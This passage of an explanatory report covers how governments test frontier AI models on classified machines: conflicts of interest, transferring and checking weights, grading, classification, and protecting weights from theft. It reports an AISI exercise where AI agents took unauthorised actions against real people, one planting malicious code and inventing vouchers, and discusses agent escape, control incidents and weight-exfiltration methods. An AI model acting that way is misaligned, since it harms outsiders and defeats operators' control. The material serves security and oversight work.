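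If the weights leak, the developer suffers most of the commercial loss. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, but a prosecution would not get the weights back. Whether the developer could recover its losses would depend on its agreement with the agency and on proof of where the thief got the copy. The source could be very hard to prove when the developer, a cloud company and a laboratory all hold copies.

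### When the cloud owner has invested in the developer

Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024, while NNSA's pilot tests of Claude were under way. Anthropic had also made Amazon its main cloud supplier. Amazon therefore had a financial stake in whether the tests made Claude easier to sell to the government or led officials to object to a model.

NNSA's specialists judged the answers, so Amazon could not directly raise Claude's score. But a cloud owner could affect a test in less direct ways. It could provide too few chips or be slow to fix faults, leaving testers with less time before a launch. It could also pass the questions to the developer, which could then train the model to refuse those questions without making it much safer in general. If the owner were hosting a competitor's model, it would have a reason to look at the results or the weights.

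There is no public evidence that Amazon did any of this. Its employees would commit a crime by leaking classified questions, and the company would risk a government business that took it more than a decade to build. These deterrents are strong, but they work less well against slow repairs or poor scheduling, which can look like ordinary incompetence. The threat of losing the customer is also weaker when only a few companies have accredited clouds.

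Other cloud companies have interests similar to Amazon's. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Google has invested in Anthropic while developing its own Gemini models. If officials tested Gemini in a Google cloud, Google would be both the developer and the owner of the computers. A national laboratory can also have mixed interests, as Livermore did when it was a customer of Anthropic.

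US procurement rules require officials to identify conflicts of interest like these and avoid or reduce them. A contract could bar the cloud company's staff from sharing test material with anyone who works on its AI investments. It could also reserve a fixed number of chips, require a record of every outage and give government auditors the right to inspect the machines. Amazon's contracts with the agencies may already contain some of these terms. But auditors would review an outage only after it happened, and the contract would not help them judge whether a three-day repair should have taken one day.

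Technical separation can reduce some of the remaining risks. The agency can keep the encryption keys to its stored questions and results, so the cloud company's staff cannot read them. Some chips can also keep data encrypted in memory while a program runs, which makes it harder for the machine's administrators to snoop. The processor still has to work on unencrypted data, so the agency must trust the chip's design and whoever has physical access to it.

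To check that nobody has swapped the model, testers can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer supplies the hash of the version it intends to release, and the testers compare it with the hash of their copy. This detects a substituted file, but not a case where the developer supplies the wrong version with its matching hash.

A better safeguard is to repeat part of the test somewhere else. Suppose NNSA puts 500 questions to a model in a company's cloud and reserves another 100 of similar difficulty for a government machine. If the model refuses nearly all of the first set but answers many of the second, someone may have leaked the first set. The difference could also come from chance or from one set being harder than the other, so it would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a leak. This check requires a second accredited machine and another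 copy of the weights to guard.

None of these measures can compel a cloud company to provide chips. The government needs either an enforceable reservation or its own computers to guarantee access to them.

### Britain's arrangement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but has close ties to the intelligence agencies. Its interim director in spring 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In a parliamentary answer in March 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that AISI worked with "the national security community" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it announced that AISI would work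 with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

AISI has been more open than the NSA about its test environment, partly because of an incident there. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, using seven models in the institute's own research environment. The developers' cyber filters were off and the models had internet access, so the environment was not air-gapped. In ten runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

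AISI ran the environment, so it could stop the runs and isolate the machines itself, which it did within an hour of the alert. It also had to warn the people affected. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. It was ready to resume most of its testing by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

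The incident report does not identify who owns the computers. Some probably belong to a cloud company, because in July AISI published a case study on using AI to find cloud misconfigurations in its research platform. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing through two public programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme (AISI). Universities host some of these machines, such as Isambard-AI at Bristol. Priority access is useful for large unclassified tests, but it does not make a shared research computer suitable for secrets.

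These accounts all concern AISI's research work. The published descriptions of the research platform don't specify where a model might be asked classified questions, which could be at AISI, at GCHQ, in a defence laboratory or at a developer's office. For nuclear weapons, Britain no longer follows the American practice of having contractors run government sites. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence took direct control of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which a private consortium had run for years. If British officials tested models there, they would not have to go through an outside operator.

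Owning the site would not guarantee access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share them. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

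The US government may also have a say. It has not published its testing framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2026) warned Parliament that Britain hosts a lot of AI infrastructure but does not fully control enough of it to rely on when it matters most. More British-owned computers would help, but AISI would still need the companies' model weights. Without the companies' cooperation, it could still test open-weight models, which AISI found in 2026 to be four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

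## How a model is brought in, tested and reported on

When a developer supplies a copy of its model for testing on a classified machine, the work has seven stages. No government has published a full record of such a test, but the usual rules for classified computers determine much of their order.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | A description of the machine, its software and its security | A signed approval with conditions |
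| Transfer | Weights and the software that runs them | Checked files on the classified machine |
| Comparison with the original | Unclassified prompts and the developer's own results | A decision on whether the copy works properly |
| Test runs | Secret questions, tasks and tools | Transcripts and logs |
| Grading | Transcripts and an answer key | Scores and experts' comments |
| Classification | A draft report | A report with each part marked |
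| Report to the developer | The parts the developer may see | Advice, and perhaps changes to the model |

### Permission to operate

Before anyone installs a model, a senior official must approve the computer system that will run it. US agencies call this form of accreditation an authorisation to operate. The team in charge describes the system's hardware, software, connections and users, and lists the measures that protect it. Assessors check those measures. The official then reads their findings and either signs to accept the remaining risk or sends the team back to fix something.

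The approval covers the system as the team described it, so a change can require a new approval, and AI software changes constantly. The serving software, which loads the weights and runs the model on prompts, relies on many open-source components, and a new model may need a version of it released only a week earlier. Security staff then have to review the new version or make the testers use the old one, which may run the model badly or not at all.

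An approval may cover a chatbot but not an agent, which is a model that can run programs and take a series of actions by itself. To test an agent's hacking ability, staff have to install attack tools, which security officers normally try to keep off a classified network. An agency can save time by getting a machine approved in advance for a class of models, but only if the next model runs on the approved software.

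### Moving the weights across

Staff have to move the model's files from an ordinary network to a classified one without creating a way for secrets to leak out. They can use a portable drive or a one-way link.

To deliver a model on a drive, the developer encrypts the files and hands the drive over. Staff scan the files on a separate computer before connecting anything to the classified machine. Once a drive has been in that machine, staff generally treat it as classified too, so the developer doesn't get it back.

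A one-way link, or data diode, does the same job with a cable. In a common design, the ordinary network's end has a light source and the classified end has only a light sensor, so data can travel in as pulses of light but nothing can travel back. This is safer than a firewall, which blocks outgoing traffic with software that might contain a mistake.

When a computer downloads a file from the internet, it confirms the pieces it receives and requests any missing ones again. A computer behind a data diode can't do either because it has no return path, so the sender adds extra data from which the receiver can reconstruct lost pieces, or sends the whole file more than once. At one gigabit per second, sending a one-terabyte file once takes a little over two hours.

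Staff then compute a hash of each file and compare it with the developer's. NSA guidance from 2025 recommends such checks for AI data in storage and transit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). A scan for malicious software is less conclusive. Some file formats for weights can carry programs that run when the file is loaded, so staff can insist on a format that holds only numbers. But no scan can reliably find behaviour that someone trained into the weights, such as a habit of writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears.

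Results come out of a classified system more slowly than files go in, because a person has to review whatever leaves. A crash report that an ordinary server could send to the developer within seconds has to wait for that review.

### OpenAI's delivery to Venado

The best-documented delivery of model weights to a government machine took place at Los Alamos in 2025. In January, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on a supercomputer called Venado. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the supercomputer.

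In May 2025, OpenAI representatives, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of o3 to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. OpenAI had released o3 to the public the month before. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has described how staff copied the files onto Venado or what happened to the drives.

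Venado's move to a classified network is harder to date. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in January that the move would happen, and Vox dates it to August. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote that the machine had moved "earlier this year", which would be an odd way to describe a move that same month. The accounts may refer to different points in a long process. Venado was on the classified network by 28 August, and August is the only month that any of the accounts gives for the move.

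The weights may therefore have reached Venado before the system joined the classified network. That would fit Vox's account that scientists used Venado for a wide range of research before the laboratory moved it to a secure network for weapons work.

OpenAI supplied o3 mainly for scientists to use in their research. Los Alamos's plans included studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". In the announcement from NNSA (2025), Teresa Robbins, then the agency's acting head, also mentioned analysing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running facilities better. The work on biological threats is the closest to safety testing, but Los Alamos has not described any test of o3's own dangerous abilities on Venado. The laboratory had previously worked with OpenAI on safety and assessed the reasoning of an earlier model, o1.

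Venado is still useful evidence about testing, because testers would need the model delivered in the same way, the same kind of machine and the same trust from the developer. It also shows two drawbacks of borrowing a research computer. The move to the secure network cut off some scientific projects, and demand for the model was overwhelming from the start, according to Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos. A team wanting to use a large part of Venado for a week of tests would have had to displace those users.

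### The hardware a test needs

A frontier model's weights can fit in a briefcase. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, so consider a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive the size of a phone.

Running the model takes much more equipment. To produce each word, the computer has to read a large share of the weights, which is fast only if they are held in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI calculations. Some models use only part of their weights for each word, but that part changes from word to word, so all the weights have to be in this memory. The imaginary model therefore needs at least a terabyte of it.

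Nvidia sells the type of chip in Venado with either 96 or 144 gigabytes of fast memory. The model's 1,000 gigabytes of weights would need 11 of the 96-gigabyte chips. The model also needs working memory to keep track of each conversation, so testers might use 16 chips. These have 1,536 gigabytes in total, which would leave 536 gigabytes for working memory.

One group can serve many users or agents at once because they share one copy of the weights, but each agent needs its own working memory. If an agent on a long task needs 20 gigabytes (the figure varies greatly with the model's design and the length of the task), one group could run 26 agents at a time. Running 1,000 agents together would then take 39 groups, or 624 chips, which is about a quarter of the 2,560 chips with accelerators in Venado.

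Testers with only one group could run the same 1,000 agents in 39 rounds. If each round took six hours, the test would last almost ten days instead of six hours. A small site can therefore run a large test if it has enough time, but it will struggle when officials need an answer before a launch.

Each agent in a hacking test also needs a target, usually a small network of simulated computers that staff reset after every run. These simulations use ordinary processors, which the site has to supply as well.

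### Checking that the copy works like the original

A matching hash shows that the file arrived intact, but the model may still behave differently because its behaviour also depends on the serving software, the chips and the settings. For example, staff who are short of memory might store each parameter in half a byte instead of a full byte, which rounds the numbers more coarsely and can make the model worse.

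Another common fault is a mistake in the prompt format. A model is trained with certain markers between the user's words and its own. If the serving software inserts the wrong ones, the model may still write fluently but reason much less well, and someone who tries a few questions may not notice.

To catch such faults, the developer can supply unclassified prompts and the results from its own servers, and the testers then run the same prompts on their copy. Comparing the replies word for word isn't very informative, because models usually generate text partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, tiny rounding differences between chips can make two copies produce different sentences.

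Scores on a large set of questions are a better guide. Suppose the original answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and the copy answers 78%. Chance could easily produce that gap, but if the copy scored 70%, it would almost certainly have a fault. Engineers can also compare the probabilities that the original and the copy give to each possible next word, which often exposes a problem after only a few prompts.

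The comparison needs to include long tasks with tools, because a copy may answer short questions perfectly and still fail as an agent. The serving software might drop the earliest part of the record when a task runs for several hours, so the agent loses its instructions. If testers miss a fault like this, they will report that the model is less dangerous than it is. The graders are unlikely to correct them, since they see only a poor answer.

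### Running the tests

The testers can now ask the secret questions. They decide beforehand how many attempts the model gets at each task, how long it can work and which tools it has, and these choices can change the result. A model that succeeds on average once in 20 tries will fail three times in a row about 86% of the time. Testers who stop after three attempts will usually conclude that the model can't do the task, but a real attacker could try hundreds of times.

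Developers often supply a reduced-safeguard model for this stage so that refusals don't hide its capabilities. Its results also indicate what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the filters. Testers can then put the same questions to the ordinary version to see how much protection the safeguards add. A model that completes 60% of the dangerous tasks without its safeguards and 5% with them is acceptable only if attackers can't remove or bypass those safeguards.

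Developers usually remove a model's refusals with further training, which can damage its abilities or leave it giving vague answers on dangerous subjects. Testers can look for damage by giving the original and modified versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Vague answers are harder to detect, because a model that withholds part of an answer can look just like one that lacks the information.

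### Agents without the internet

Isolation affects agents more than chatbots. Like a human hacker, an agent on a connected machine can read a manual, search for an error message, download missing software or look up a flaw published the day before. On an air-gapped network, it has only what staff brought in. If a task needs a software library that nobody thought to copy, the agent may spend hours writing a replacement, and its score will partly reflect how well staff prepared the network.

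Software on an isolated network also gets old, because updates have to go through the same transfer and review as everything else. In June, an agent may be working with tools from March, which may not match the versions it learned to use in training. The simulated targets can also go out of date, which matters if the test is meant to show whether an agent could break into the computers companies use now.

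Testing at a classified site also loses much of the help that the developer's engineers could give. Each company builds its own scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, stores its notes and restarts it when it gets stuck, and the company's engineers know which settings work best. In their own offices, they might see from the logs that the search tool had been returning empty pages, but they may not be able to see logs from a classified site. Test staff would then have to describe the fault in unclassified terms, perhaps "it stops after about forty steps", and try whatever the engineers suggest.

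These problems mostly lower scores, so a low score from an offline agent is weak evidence that the model is safe. A high score is stronger evidence of capability, because an agent that can break into a test network without the web could probably do at least as well with it.

Testers can narrow the performance gap between isolated and connected machines by bringing in manuals, popular software libraries and a searchable copy of useful websites. They can also measure the gap by running the same unclassified tasks on both. If an agent completes 60% of the tasks on the connected machine and 45% on the isolated one, its score on the secret tasks is probably too low as well. The size of the correction would still be uncertain, because the secret tasks might depend on the web more or less than the unclassified ones do.

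Isolation keeps an agent from attacking strangers on the internet, as agents did during the British institute's hacking exercise in July 2026. But an agent that got out of its test machine might find weapons designs or intelligence reports on the classified network, so testers also have to separate the test machines from the rest of that network.

### Grading by cleared experts

A computer can grade many hacking tasks by checking whether the agent retrieved a hidden file. Answers to weapons questions have to be graded by experts, who are scarce. Suppose a test produces 500 replies, each takes 20 minutes to assess, and two experts grade every reply independently. Grading would take about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks for one person. Five people could finish in under two weeks, if their managers could spare them from their normal jobs.

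Two graders are better than one because experts disagree, especially about replies that are partly right. A specialist may also fill in the missing steps of a vague reply from memory without noticing that a novice couldn't. A written scoring guide makes this less likely if it requires graders to judge only what the reply contains.

Graders also need something to compare the model's answers with. Testers could ask scientists without clearances to answer some of the same questions from the open literature, then mix their answers with the model's and hide who wrote which. If the graders rated the two sets equally, the model would add little except speed to what a competent person could find in a library.

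Under need-to-know rules, an expert on one part of a weapon may not be allowed to read about another, so different people may grade different replies. Each could reasonably conclude that their own share was harmless, while nobody checked whether the replies together made a workable plan. At least one grader needs permission to see all the replies.

A second AI model could sort the replies and send only the worrying ones to experts. It would also have to run on an accredited machine, since it would process the secret questions. Experts would have to check a sample of the replies it filtered out.

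### Classifying the results and telling the developer

Staff usually treat everything from a classified machine, including a model's harmless remarks, as classified until someone reviews it. The reviewer checks the draft report against a classification guide, a list of which facts are classified and at what level, then marks each paragraph with its level. For example, the model's score of 12 out of 40 might be unclassified, while the list of questions it answered correctly is Secret. Putting such facts in separate paragraphs makes it much easier to produce a version for the developer.

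If reviewers miss a secret, or miss what several harmless facts reveal together, the report will disclose classified information. Reviewers may also withhold too much, because they are likely to get into more trouble for releasing a secret than for withholding something harmless. The developer would then receive a report with little in it.

According to NIST, CAISI's agreements are meant to lead to voluntary improvements in companies' products, and evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Developers therefore have to receive some of the findings. Officials can give them a general verdict, name a broad subject that needs stronger safeguards, or write an unclassified example that shows the same weakness. NNSA gave Anthropic this kind of advice in its list of risk indicators for the company's nuclear classifier.

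Officials can also brief company employees who have clearances. Those employees learn more, but they can't explain it to the colleagues who will do most of the repair work. An engineer told only to "tighten the filter on this subject" may block too little, or block many legitimate questions to be safe.

Even a good report can be useless if it arrives late. The voluntary US programme of 2026 has a 30-day window before release, and two weeks of grading would take nearly half of it. The developer may also have kept training the model in the meantime, in which case testers would need to rerun at least some of the questions on the newer version, and again after any repair.

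### When an unclassified model produces Restricted Data

Suppose a weapons scientist with a security clearance visits a developer's office and asks its model an ordinary question about nuclear physics. The model, which learned only from public sources, replies with a figure that the scientist knows to be secret and correct. Nobody else in the room has noticed that the reply contains a secret.

The reply may well be Restricted Data, because the legal definition makes no exception for information that a machine produced or that its owner didn't recognise. Until the Energy Department's leaders rule on it, the scientist would have to treat the reply as possibly classified, not discuss it in the room, and report it later over a secure channel.

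Removing the reply could be awkward, because copies might be in the company's logs, backups and monitoring tools. Security staff could lock or erase every copy themselves on a government system, but on a company's servers they would need the company's help, and the company would know from a request to delete one conversation that it contained something important. Staff could hide which conversation mattered by asking the company to delete thousands, but the company would lose a lot of useful records.

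The same reply would not cause this problem on a machine accredited for Restricted Data, so testers have a strong reason to use one whenever they expect a model to do well.

The classification status of the weights is unsettled. Answering a question does not change them, so whatever enabled the model to produce the secret figure was there before the scientist asked. One view is that the weights therefore contain Restricted Data, because anyone who has them can get the figure by asking the right question, much as anyone with the key can read an encrypted document.

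The argument against classifying the weights is that the model may have worked out the figure from public physics. The weights would then contain a skill rather than the figure itself, and a textbook does not become secret because a clever reader could derive something secret from it. The case for classification is even weaker if the model gives the correct figure once in a thousand attempts and wrong ones otherwise, since a reader without a clearance couldn't tell which to believe.

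If officials decided that the weights were Restricted Data, the developer might have to withdraw a product with millions of users and guard every copy. If the weights were already public, withdrawal would be impossible, and the decision would reveal where to find the restricted information. Officials therefore have good reason to avoid ruling on the question, although these practical difficulties don't show which view is legally correct.

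There is less doubt about how to handle copies inside a government site. If a laboratory trains a model further on secret weapons data, it has to protect the new weights as classified. It would normally protect an unaltered copy installed on a classified machine in the same way, but this handling rule does not make the developer's original secret.

Officials can tell the developer very little about the reply. They can't confirm a correct figure, and if they denied every wrong one, their silence about a figure would confirm it. The Energy Department therefore generally declines to comment on whether already public material contains nuclear secrets. It could ask the company to restrict access to its logs or block a broad subject, and could brief employees with the right clearance. Other employees might have to protect information without knowing which part was sensitive.

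### The October 2026 guidance on incidents

An agent can also cause trouble during a test by doing something nobody asked it to do. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on preparing for this, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect civilian government networks and essential services. The advice covers both training and evaluation, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that it is aimed especially at models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards.

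The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and breaks the limits its operator set, whether or not this affects anyone outside. If an attacker tricks the agent with a hidden message, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so they don't treat the event as primarily a control incident. They also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

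Their ten practices cover an incident from beginning to end. Before a test, organisations should limit what agents can reach, be able to stop them quickly, and train staff to respond. During the test, they should watch for unexpected activity and check that the monitoring works. If something goes wrong, they should keep the evidence and shut the activity down, then strengthen the containment before resuming. They should also work with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

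The agencies wrote the practices mainly for the AI industry, but NSA also called them particularly important for people who protect national security systems. Much of the advice suits a classified site, where an air gap, for example, limits network access more strictly than most companies would accept. Public reporting is the hardest part to apply, because an account of how an agent escaped could reveal the layout of a classified network or an unfixed weakness. The site could still report the incident to cleared officials and publish a general description later.

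More detailed advice may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, identifies areas for future work, including an update to the institute's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clearer rules about who is responsible when a developer, a deployer and a user are all involved. A classified test can also involve a cloud company and a laboratory contractor, and all the parties would need to agree beforehand on who may stop the test.

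## How model weights are protected

A government that holds a copy of a frontier model has to protect a company's most valuable property as well as its own secrets. Stealing a model requires taking nearly all of its weights, whereas a page of notes may be enough to reveal a weapons secret. The amount of data makes it harder to get the weights out of a building unnoticed, although they fit on a portable drive.

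*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of stealing weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other computer systems.

Outside hackers often begin with a software flaw or an employee's password. The best-funded groups keep stocks of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Insiders already have access, and they may act out of greed, anger, conviction or fear of blackmail. A supplier can deliver a chip or a software update that someone has tampered with. Physical intruders can steal a drive or leave something behind, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. A capable intelligence service would combine these methods, perhaps by bribing a cleaner to plug in the cable.

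### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to stop each group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
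| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND based the levels on interviews with about 30 experts, not on measured rates of theft. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations.

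A classified site does not automatically reach SL5. That level requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence, along with other measures such as formal verification of key hardware and a constant search for unknown flaws. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI companies, is developing a detailed AI security standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. In their design, a developer does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The model weights are kept within that network in smaller sealed networks called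 weight enclaves, which run only software that staff have tested and approved.

The draft focuses on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. The task force wants developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

A thief might also want algorithmic insights, the ideas that make a model better or cheaper to train. A later RAND report extends the five levels to these insights, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. This risk is lower at a test site, because its staff can run a model without knowing how the developer trained it.

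### How well developers protect their own copies

In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3. The essay credits Anthropic with two measures that resemble SL4. The company lets only approved programs run, and it limits outgoing data, though it enforces that limit through the network rather than in the dedicated hardware that SL4 requires. When Anthropic introduced its limits on outgoing data, it described its security measures as protection against non-state attackers.

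The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was "well below" what they needed to defend against a state like China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

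Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But the company's August risk report described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that standard. RAND and Anthropic may disagree about the exact level of security, but they agree that the company can't reliably keep out a determined state.

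Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry. Reaching that level would be expensive, and Rosen told the Financial Times that developers would have to isolate systems, tighten their supply chains and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow their work. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that dozens of data centres could be impossible to retrofit.

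Classified sites have already paid many of these costs, which is the main reason to expect them to be safer.

### Protections at a classified site

No government has published the precautions it takes to protect a developer's weights. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues borrows heavily from the US rules for SCIFs, so it is a reasonable guide to what a strict site would do.

**Physical control.** In the draft, the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and people enter through interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals from computers that an eavesdropper could interpret. Guards have five minutes to respond to an alarm if staff leave sensitive material out, or 15 if they lock it away. These measures work against burglars, visitors and eavesdroppers, but do little about a technician with a valid badge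 or equipment tampered with before delivery.

Hackers can't reach an air-gapped machine over the internet, which rules out most would-be thieves. But staff still carry files in, and in 2008 an infected flash drive put malicious software on the US military's classified networks. To steal model weights, such software would then have to send a terabyte or so back out, which is very hard without an insider's help. An air gap also doesn't protect the weights from other users of the same classified network, some of whom may work at distant sites.

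**Clearances.** Government investigators check a person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record before granting a clearance. These checks may catch a planted applicant or someone who is easy to blackmail, but they cannot predict whether a loyal employee will later change sides. Companies have fewer investigative powers, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

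The draft requires two authorised people to be present in the secure area at all times, and two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. A site can enforce joint approval by splitting an encryption key so that neither person can use it alone. The NSA said it would introduce a two-person rule for systems administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor in that role, took large numbers of secret files in 2013. The rule stops a lone thief, but two people can conspire, and one may approve the other's request without reading it.

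If the site encrypts stored weights, someone who steals a drive can't read them without the key. But the weights are decrypted while the model runs on an ordinary chip, so an administrator who controls the machine can copy them from its memory.

Encryption may also be weaker than it looks. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and five other companies urged everyone to move to post-quantum methods, which mainly replace the techniques computers use to agree on keys and sign files. Weights sent over a network are probably more exposed than weights on an encrypted drive whose key is carried separately by hand. Thiergart and colleagues had already called for two encryption devices from different suppliers on any link between sites, so that a flaw in one would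 not expose the data.

An access log records who opened which file and when. It can help investigators identify a thief and may deter people who expect to be caught, but it can't block a theft by itself, and someone has to read it. An administrator may also be able to alter the log, which is why RAND's SL4 calls for protecting logs in hardware.

**Limits on outgoing data.** Weights are far larger than the answers a model produces, so a site can send the answers out through a connection too slow for the weights. If special hardware limited the connection to 100 kilobits per second, it could carry about 2,000 words of text per second, but a one-terabyte set of weights would take two and a half years to send.

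*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression designed for theft can greatly reduce the time needed to transfer stolen weights. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the transfer from two and a half years to less than eight months. During a 30-day test, the connection could carry about 13% of the compressed file.

Thieves can also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking those replies so that a covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would interfere with legitimate work without stopping thieves. Interference is less of a concern at a test site, which has no paying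 customers and mostly needs to send out transcripts and scores. These limits don't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

When a test ends, staff can erase the model weights and shred the drives that held them. If the stored copy was encrypted, they can also destroy the key. This removes the risk of a later theft from that site, provided they also destroy any backups. It can't undo an earlier theft, and the developer will usually have to rely on the site's assurance that no copy remains.

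These protections suit weights quite well, since the review that keeps secrets from leaving a classified network would also catch most attempts to send out a huge file. But clearances and need-to-know rules exist to protect government information, so a site could follow all of them and still give dozens of cleared administrators access to a company's model.

### Three designs

If the weights stay with the developer, testing creates no second copy to steal. The weights are only as safe as the developer's own security, but that risk would exist without the test. The government's main worry is that the developer may be able to read its test questions.

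Giving outsiders access to a model creates a risk that unauthorised people will use it. This is much less serious than theft of the model, because the developer can close the account. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Unauthorised use would be more serious if the testers' accounts gave access to a model with reduced safeguards.

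Running a copy of the model on a government machine protects the test questions, but it creates a second place from which the weights could be stolen. The developer also has no independent way to see what happens to them there. At least one company has accepted this arrangement for a released model, as the delivery to Venado showed.

The third design aims to hide the weights from the machine's operator and the questions from the developer. The method is called confidential computing, and it works roughly as follows:

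1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip measures the software it has loaded and uses a key to sign a statement describing it.
3. The developer checks the statement. If the software is the agreed version, the developer releases the key to the encrypted weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read.
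5. The testers send their questions into the same area, and the software returns the answers only to them.

The developer and the government both have to inspect the software beforehand, since a hidden instruction could send the test questions to the developer or the weights to the government. An air gap prevents the developer from checking the statement over the internet. Staff could instead carry the statement out and the key in, or the developer could put a sealed device on the site to check it.

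RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, but it was not yet ready for production. Chips have since improved, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation offers a version of it, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that parts of its protection depend on the machine's main processor rather than the AI chip. Commercial versions also lack a defence against someone who combines several permitted operations to extract the weights.

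The larger difficulty is that a government site has physical possession of the machine, and manufacturers do not promise that their hardware will withstand physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read data passing between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys that Intel processors use to prove they are running protected software, and showed that an attacker could use these keys to fake the protection of Nvidia's AI chips too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that highly sensitive national security sites may need stronger hardware made specifically to protect weights.

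In at least one pilot, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and Britain's AISI to run an evaluation inside a protected Nvidia chip. Using public stand-ins for the model and the questions, the partners showed that the tester could get results without seeing the weights or revealing the questions. The pilot is encouraging evidence that the steps work together, but it does not show that the hardware would resist a skilled attacker or that the method works for a frontier model spread across dozens of chips. No government has announced a classified test of this kind.

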